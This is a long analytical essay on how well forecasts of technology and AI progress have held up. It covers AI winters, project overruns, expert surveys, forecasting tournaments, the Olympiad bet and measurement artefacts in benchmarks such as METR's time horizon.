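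The closest thing to a systematic study comes from marketing research. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries, and recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. Performance typically stayed flat for a while and then jumped. The estimated average wait between improvements ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent lighting.

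They then held back the last five years of data and tested several ways of predicting them. A forecast of no change was typically off by a factor of about 1.3, and an exponential trend by about 1.6. Their own model, which predicts how long each wait will last and how big the next step will be, did slightly better than the no-change forecast. Some errors were much larger. For LED lighting, all eight methods in a more detailed comparison were off by a factor of three or more.

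This is good evidence that "nothing much will happen" deserves some weight in a five-year forecast of an ordinary product. It's weaker evidence about AI, where new records are frequent. A quiet period suggests a stall only if the technology normally improves often. If improvements arrive at random, a technology that improves every 20 years on average has a 78% chance of going five years without an improvement. For magnetic storage, the chance is 2%.

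A stall may also end. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained the lead with a big improvement after almost 20 years.

### The AI winters

AI has had two long slumps, known as AI winters. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. A US government committee had already concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most funding for it stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had delivered little of what its researchers had promised, partly because methods that worked on toy problems had far too many possibilities to search on real ones. Britain then ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities, and DARPA became much less willing to fund open-ended AI research.

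The second winter, from about 1987 to 1993, followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The rules were expensive to maintain and often failed on unforeseen cases. Many of these programs ran on specialized computers, and the market for those computers collapsed in 1987 as ordinary machines became good enough and much cheaper. DARPA cut its AI spending again soon afterwards.

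Two AI winters in the 70 years since the field began in 1956 is a rate of about 3% a year, but with only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.3% to 10%. The winters were slumps in funding and commercial use more than in ability, and chess programs' ratings kept rising throughout the second one. The early field depended on a few government agencies for funding, so one critical report could do it serious damage. A slowdown in today's larger and mostly private industry would probably have different causes.

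### Late projects

There is much more evidence about projects that run late or over budget. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. Only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns ranged from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear waste storage, with information technology at 73% and nuclear power stations at 120%.

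The average for information technology is a little misleading because a minority of projects with very large overruns raises it. About 18% of IT projects went over budget by at least half, and those projects averaged overruns of 447%. Peter Love and other critics argue that Flyvbjerg's figures exaggerate the problem by comparing final costs with estimates made before anyone had settled the design. That could explain part of the average overrun, but probably not overruns of several hundred percent.

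Individuals make the same mistake with small tasks. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students how long they would take to finish their theses. They predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Their average estimate if everything went as badly as possible was 49 days.

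By this standard, the error in Christiano's 2016 robotaxi forecast was ordinary. The students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and robotaxis took about 1.4 times as long as he had predicted to reach ten cities. However, both sets of evidence on late projects concern people planning work that they or their organizations will do. This evidence is a good reason to distrust a company's launch date but a weaker reason to distrust a trend, because a measured rate of progress already includes the delays that slowed earlier work.

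### The missing failures

Failed technologies leave thinner records than successful ones. Sood and colleagues included only technologies that had reached the market. AI Impacts mostly tracked records, such as the height of the tallest building, which don't decline when builders give up. A technology that never worked may have no data points, though Sempere's list does include perpetual motion machines. As of about 2020, researchers had reliable long-run measurements only for fields that cover less than 15% of US patents.

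The published evidence therefore probably understates how often technologies stall, while AI Impacts' search overstates how often an ordinary trend leaps. The 32% for leaps is the share of selected trends that jumped a century ahead of trend at least once in their history, while Flyvbjerg's 91.5% is the share of projects that missed a budget or a deadline, sometimes by very little. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that stalls are about three times as common as leaps.

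### Does a worse version always come first?

We can't tell from the counts which pattern is normal, so much depends on a general argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano's case for smooth progress is mainly economic. If an ability is valuable, many people will try to build it, and a worse version is nearly always easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build and sell the worse version first. The good version will then improve on something people already use. Christiano accepts that leaps can happen where few people were trying, but expects them to become rarer as a field attracts more money.

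Yudkowsky objects that history looks smooth largely because people pick the right measure afterwards. He also emphasizes thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes slightly more than one, the reaction grows exponentially. He sees human intelligence as a similar case, since human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology. AI companies do select for useful abilities, so he expects them to find the intermediate versions that evolution skipped.

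One commenter on Sempere's post takes the complaint about hindsight further, arguing that with enough archival work, even the Industrial Revolution becomes continuous on some graph. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, such as the Aztecs when large European ships appeared. Other commenters disagreed about the language model GPT-3, released in 2020. It seemed to be on trend in how well it predicted text, but one of them pointed out that a model can be on trend by that measure and still be a leap in reasoning or writing code.

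The AI Impacts data give Christiano some support. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature that was only part of what made a product useful, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged 4.6 leaps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, and they had two leaps between them, neither large. Several of the famous leaps also weren't very useful. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Ocean liners, whose owners competed to hold the title for fastest crossing, improved gradually for about eighty years.

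The transatlantic flight is harder to fit into the argument, because the leap happened even though Christiano's principle held and a worse version came first. In 1903, the Wright brothers' airplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, as fast as the best liner of 1909, but only for hundreds of feet. Airplanes became faster and flew farther over the next 16 years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the required distance of at least 1,600 miles. The record then jumped to reflect all of that progress at once.

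Someone who followed airplanes closely could have foreseen this. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, which flew without power for most of its journey. To cross the Atlantic that way, a missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots, many times faster than any airplane of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so a forecaster could have predicted that the first rocket with enough range would break the speed record by a wide margin. The worse version is a warning only to people who are tracking the right technology and know which threshold it has to cross.

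Reliability can be a threshold of this kind. Waymo's cars drove better each year, but nearly all of them had a safety driver, so the number of driverless rides stayed close to zero. Once the company could remove the driver, the same gradual improvement produced rapid growth in driverless rides. A forecaster who counted only those rides would have seen a stall followed by a leap.

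## In which direction have AI forecasts missed?

Most of the oldest AI forecasts gave dates that were too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1979 to 1994.

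Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that the wider field was less confident. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The other 42% thought it would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022 (percentages are rounded).

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite their work as showing that forecasters tended to put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they made the forecast. A predicted date that moves back a year every year gives little information about AI. Few early forecasters gave probabilities, so the record that can be scored properly starts much later.

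### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates with what had happened seven years later. By his count, six milestones came early and six were late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals was that no program had yet beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

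Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same wording and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. The researchers also predicted that a program would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but Alexander's judges thought one already was in 2019.

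The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to count as early, and none could yet count as late. The tally of nine early and none late is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that researchers underestimated progress. It is more telling that eight of the nine came before the date by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have come that early.

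The 2016 result is also less impressive than it looks. Fifteen of the 32 medians, including those for all six early milestones, fell in exactly 2026, ten years after the survey. In 2022, 22 of the medians were exactly five or ten years away. Respondents seem to have used round numbers to mean "fairly hard" and "hard", and Alexander suspects something similar. By his figures, the typical predicted date moved three years later in the six years between surveys. Forecasters who habitually answer "about five years" will look right or badly wrong depending on whether the breakthrough happens to come in five years or three months.

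The largest error in either survey became clear only in 2026. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so the first forecast was forty years too late and the second was eleven years too late.

### Two tests of knowledge and mathematics

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt funded a contest on the platform Hypermind, where forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best AI scores on several standard tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, on which the record was then 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams that go up to postgraduate level.

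For June 30, 2022, forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were far in the upper tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasts were more accurate for recognizing actions in videos, where progress was slightly faster than expected. Progress was slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering (66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%).

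The MATH result came from Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline fallen one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too optimistic. Test scores can stay flat for a year and then jump, so the accuracy of a forecast for a particular day depends heavily on luck. Still, the forecasters were wrong to give such a jump almost no probability.

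A year later, forecasters who had taken the news into account did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scores Steinhardt's own predictions for June 2023 alongside other people's. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that just combining two published methods should give about 74%.

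He had also written down where he expected the improvement on MATH to come from. He could easily imagine a gain of 14 points, but the actual gain was about 19. He had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. Most of the improvements he had listed only as possibilities also happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that followed.

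| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One such surprise would prove little, but all four of these events happened. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1-in-500 chance of that. But like the missed driving promises, they had a common cause, in this case advances in language models, so it is fairer to count them as one or two surprises than as four.

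The superforecasters' very low forecasts may partly reflect outdated information. In the first stage of the tournament, they put 95% probability on a MATH score below 55% in 2024, even though Minerva reached 50% during the summer of the tournament. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time to revise, but he still considers the forecast a sign of poor intuitions about AI.

The same participants, superforecasters included, were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and they expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Across all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, which were to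 assume no change or to continue the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median didn't clearly beat continuing the trend.

### The Olympiad gold medal

The best-known opposing forecasts about AI concern the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance and looked for something to bet on. Christiano set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, which they later treated as 16%.

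In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached the gold standard, with 35 points out of 42. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened.

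| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky won, but nobody in the table expected an AI to win gold. He had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, that person should have given Christiano only about 10% more weight than Yudkowsky. Christiano thought doubling might be too large an update because neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

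He had also explained beforehand why the bet was a weak test of their wider disagreement. There was almost no trend in AI theorem proving to extrapolate, and little money had gone into it. His general argument for smooth progress applies to crowded fields, so a leap in theorem proving did not contradict it. But he said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very abrupt AI takeoff from 30% to 50%, and that it would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

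### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Miles Brundage's forecasts for 2017 erred in the other direction. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that all his mistakes came from expecting too much. He had given a 70% chance to a superhuman score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, 70% to a really impressive advance in applying what an AI has learned on one task to another, and 60% each to essentially solving speech recognition and to a top-three StarCraft program that used deep learning, but none of these happened.

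He reported a Brier score of 0.22, a little better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. His calculation seems to include one forecast he said he had left out, and without it the score is 0.21. His calibration was better than this sounds, since his confidence in the 11 remaining forecasts averaged 70% and seven of them, or 64%, came true.

His best forecasts predicted AI systems' average and median scores on Atari games by extending past trends, and all three were right. But they were right only because DeepMind and others used far more computing power or data than earlier researchers had. If he had limited the forecasts to systems using similar resources to the earlier ones, all three would have failed and his Brier score would have been about 0.30. His worst forecasts relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. He also noticed that several of his forecasts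 had only a lower limit ("at least superhuman"), so they could prove too optimistic but never too pessimistic.

Most of the famous overestimates since then have come from company leaders and enthusiasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as one of its four misses, against one hit. The other misses are Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

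Amodei had not said whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. That may well have been right, but these were a few of the heaviest users of AI. There was no reliable count for the whole software industry, and 90% was almost certainly far too high for ordinary companies.

*2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and AI solved none of them that year.

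### The newest scores

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly to track changes in their views. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between mid-August and mid-September 2025. According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

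The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was proved in November 2026, about 14 months after the panel answered. McLau's predicted date was less than a year too early, though he named the wrong company's models. The panel thought a proof unlikely even with four more years. McLau's 60% forecast had a Brier score of 0.36 and the panel's 20% forecast scored 0.64, where lower is better. The cautious forecast was less accurate in this case, though the many other enthusiasts of 2025 did worse than McLau.

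The most informative recent test is a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, who made forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results below. Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which the last column checks against the outcomes.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
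|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
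| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share expected. (Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld outcome upward from 66.3%, so the figure in that row may be slightly off.) These forecasters expected very fast progress, and on benchmarks they were right about both the pace and how uncertain to be.

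They did much worse on revenue, partly because of an old starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold, while many forecasters assumed it would double or triple each year. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The FrontierMath forecasts show how much timing can matter. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% in December 2024, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that this score was already higher than the median forecast of earlier respondents for the end of 2025. Later respondents overreacted slightly, and their median was too high. The overall median of 40% was good in part because the two groups' errors partly cancelled out.

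Early results for 2026 suggest that AI is progressing faster than forecast. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports on forecasts its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the time horizon of AI agents on software tasks already looked clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By summer, the author thought this forecast had failed too, but then decided the case was more ambiguous.

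### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate deployment?

These results suggest that AI does better than forecast on tests but worse than forecast in real-world use. The table sorts the main forecasts, including those about driving, by what they predicted and how far ahead. "Too cautious" means that the event came sooner or the number was higher than the forecaster expected.

| Kind of forecast | Too cautious | About right | Too bold |
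|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and technical feats, up to about two years ahead | MATH and MMLU for 2022; the 2022 tournament's test scores; Cybench | Steinhardt and Metaculus for 2023; RE-Bench; FrontierMath | Brundage on StarCraft and speech; resistance to image tampering; SWE-bench Verified; McLau |
| Tests and technical feats, further ahead | Olympiad gold; the 2022 survey; a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Much of the 2016 survey | Simon on chess; Angry Birds |
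| Use, money and public reaction, up to about two years ahead | AI companies' revenue | None | Amodei on code; AI agents in the workforce; public concern; Musk's robotaxis |
| Use, money and public reaction, further ahead | None | Christiano's 2023 robotaxi median | Lyft's and Baidu's promises; Christiano's 2016 forecast; radiologists |

The pattern is visible, but every row with more than a few entries has exceptions. In coding, for example, the survey participants overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and so did *AI 2027*, which predicted 85% for mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Revenue is the most important exception in the other direction, because it measures what customers will pay for, and even a very bullish group underestimated it by half.

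The fairest test comes from a set of questions chosen before the answers were known. Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 of them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, working out where each true value fell in the forecasters' combined distribution. If the forecasters were unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles of those distributions.

When Prieto divided the questions by subject, he found that forecasts for benchmarks were too low, while those for computing power and numbers of publications were too high. Forecasts for economic indicators were slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain. The evidence that forecasts were too low on benchmarks is therefore decent, but the evidence that they were too high on other measures is much weaker. Prieto also doubts that some of those other measures had much to do with AI. The computing questions,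 for instance, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so they can't show whether the pattern held later.

A more basic problem with comparing the rows is that different kinds of people made the forecasts. Most of the benchmark forecasts come from surveys and tournaments, where people gave probabilities and had no product to sell. Most of the bold deployment forecasts come from executives who were promoting a product. Brundage, who had nothing to sell, was too bold about benchmarks in 2017, and the 2025 survey participants were too cautious about revenue. So the difference between tests and deployment may partly reflect whether the forecasters had a product to sell.

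When a forecast was made also seems to matter. Forecasts from 2016 and 2017 were about right or slightly too bold. Those from 2021 and 2022, just before language models improved rapidly, were much too cautious. Forecasters had caught up by the start of 2025, but the first scores from 2026 show them being too cautious again. This could be because forecasters mostly project the recent pace of progress, so they fall behind when it speeds up and overshoot when it slows down. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since there are only four or five periods to compare.

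Some of the apparent difference between short-range and long-range forecasts comes from when their errors show up. If someone predicts a breakthrough in ten years and it comes after two, the forecast is already wrong. If the breakthrough is going to take twenty, nobody can call the forecast too bold until ten years have passed. A prediction for next year can prove too bold within a year. A list of misses compiled before the long-range deadlines pass will therefore tend to contain long-range forecasts that were too cautious and short-range ones that were too bold, even if forecasters have no bias. The Olympiad questions and the 2022 tournament avoid this problem because they had fixed deadlines, and their forecasts were also too cautious, so the underestimates of 2021 and 2022 were real.

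The evidence better supports the generalization that benchmarks are easier to forecast than the wider effects of AI. In the 2025 survey, forecasts of revenue were off by a factor of two and forecasts of public concern by a factor of three, in opposite directions, while no benchmark forecast was off by more than about a quarter. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, mostly held up, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly did not.

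### Narrow error bars

Some forecasting errors can be detected before anyone knows the outcome. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how the best AI would rank in a programming contest, the readers' intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result fell inside more than half of them (Carlini, 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*). At least half of these 90% intervals were therefore certain to be wrong.

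Carlini found the same overconfidence in optimists and skeptics. Many people were 90% sure of ranges about as narrow as $300 billion to $500 billion for the value of the most valuable AI company. On the programming question, anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100%. Participants in the 2025 survey did far better on benchmarks, perhaps because they had a starting score and were forecasting only a year ahead. On revenue, their 80% intervals contained the answer 58% of the time.

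### How selective memory distorts the record

People remember forecasts that failed dramatically, and retelling makes the failures look worse. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. The full forecast was still a bad one for 1980, but it was less ridiculous than the quotation suggests.

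Another famous prediction may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the Moon alone.

Collections of forecasts have the same weakness on a larger scale. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual predictions in one widely used collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer happened to question in 2011 and 2012. Such a list can't show what experts in general believed. AI Forecast Ledger aims to record the loudest predictions, and people rarely get attention for saying that next year will be much like this one. Its score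 of one success in five settled forecasts therefore doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

Reporting only selected forecasts can make even well-calibrated forecasters look bad. If a group makes 200 forecasts at 90% confidence and is exactly calibrated, 20 will fail. A critic who publishes only those 20 can make the group look overconfident, even though every example is real. An admirer could likewise make bold predictions look skilled by citing only the one person in fifty whose prediction came true despite a 2% chance.

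Surveys and tournaments are much less vulnerable, because the organizers fix the questions first and count every answer. But the organizers still choose the questions, and they are likely to pick tests that AI does badly on but that researchers have started to work on, since nobody learns much from a test that is already solved or hopeless. Scores on such tests have a lot of room to rise, and people are trying to raise them. This may be one reason forecasts have so often been too low on benchmarks. If so, those misses are a poor guide to abilities that nobody has built a test for.

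## How can a real change of pace be told from a measurement effect or a catch-up?

Several graphs of AI progress have turned sharply upward since 2024. Some of these bends reflect faster progress, but others may come from how researchers calculate the scores, or from one company catching up after falling behind. Anyone who mistakes bends of the second kind for a lasting change of pace will extrapolate much too steeply.

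### How scoring can create a leap

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of such tasks (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The error rate per step fell fourfold and then fivefold, a fairly steady improvement. But someone who counts only finished tasks sees a sudden leap from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

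This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

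Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, which could count an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. When they counted how many digits a model would have to change, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They could make image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

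Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even under the Brier score, which gives credit for partial confidence. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that some jumps can be predicted. When they trained small models specifically on a task, the jump appeared at a smaller size, which helped them estimate when ordinary models would make the same jump.

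A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter a great deal to users. A proof fails if one step is wrong, so the wave of solved mathematics problems in 2026 may partly reflect steady improvement crossing this kind of threshold. Someone tracking accuracy per step could have seen the jump coming, but only if they had chosen that measure beforehand, as Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight implies.

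### How tests can create a stall

A test can also make steady progress look like a slowdown when it becomes too easy. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly grow by the same factor (about 2.7) each year. Starting from 50%, its score rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, although by this measure the model's progress hasn't slowed. Errors in the answer key can make scores level off even sooner.

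METR's time horizon has a ceiling too, at about 16 hours, because METR has few longer tasks. Above that ceiling, a model could improve a lot without the tests showing it, or its estimate could jump because of one or two lucky successes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

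Replacing the old tasks helps, but it also changes the measurement scale. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) reported that the change shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. That difference alone would turn 109 days into about 90, so nearly all of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. The old figure isn't necessarily the right one, though, because the new tasks may be more representative.

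Even with a fixed set of tasks, equal proportional increases in time horizon can require different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so part of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. The easy stretch can't explain why horizons kept doubling at least as fast in 2025.

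The doubling time does hold up well against another source of error, uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were far less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. A forecaster can therefore trust the rate more than any claim that AI has reached, say, a ten-hour horizon. However, the check couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the rate.

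### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around saturation by combining many tests. It uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its standard form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

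where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The price is that the index has no natural unit. The size of a ten-point gain depends on how far apart the method places the hard tests and the easy ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the index and three other measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a straight line and several that steepen, and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. They then added one more data point and repeated the process. This is a better test than choosing the curve that fits best in hindsight, because a flexible curve can always fit past data.

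The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily steepening curves predicted the data about as well, so the current rate of growth is uncertain.

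The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. But the result fits a worry that the other three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, may not reflect AI progress in general. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best where a computer can check the answer. The acceleration of 2024 seems real for that kind of work, but the evidence that it extended to other work is much weaker.

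The index usually tracks the best model from any company, which can hide differences between companies. After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist analyzed the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The doubling of the slope in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, about a year later.

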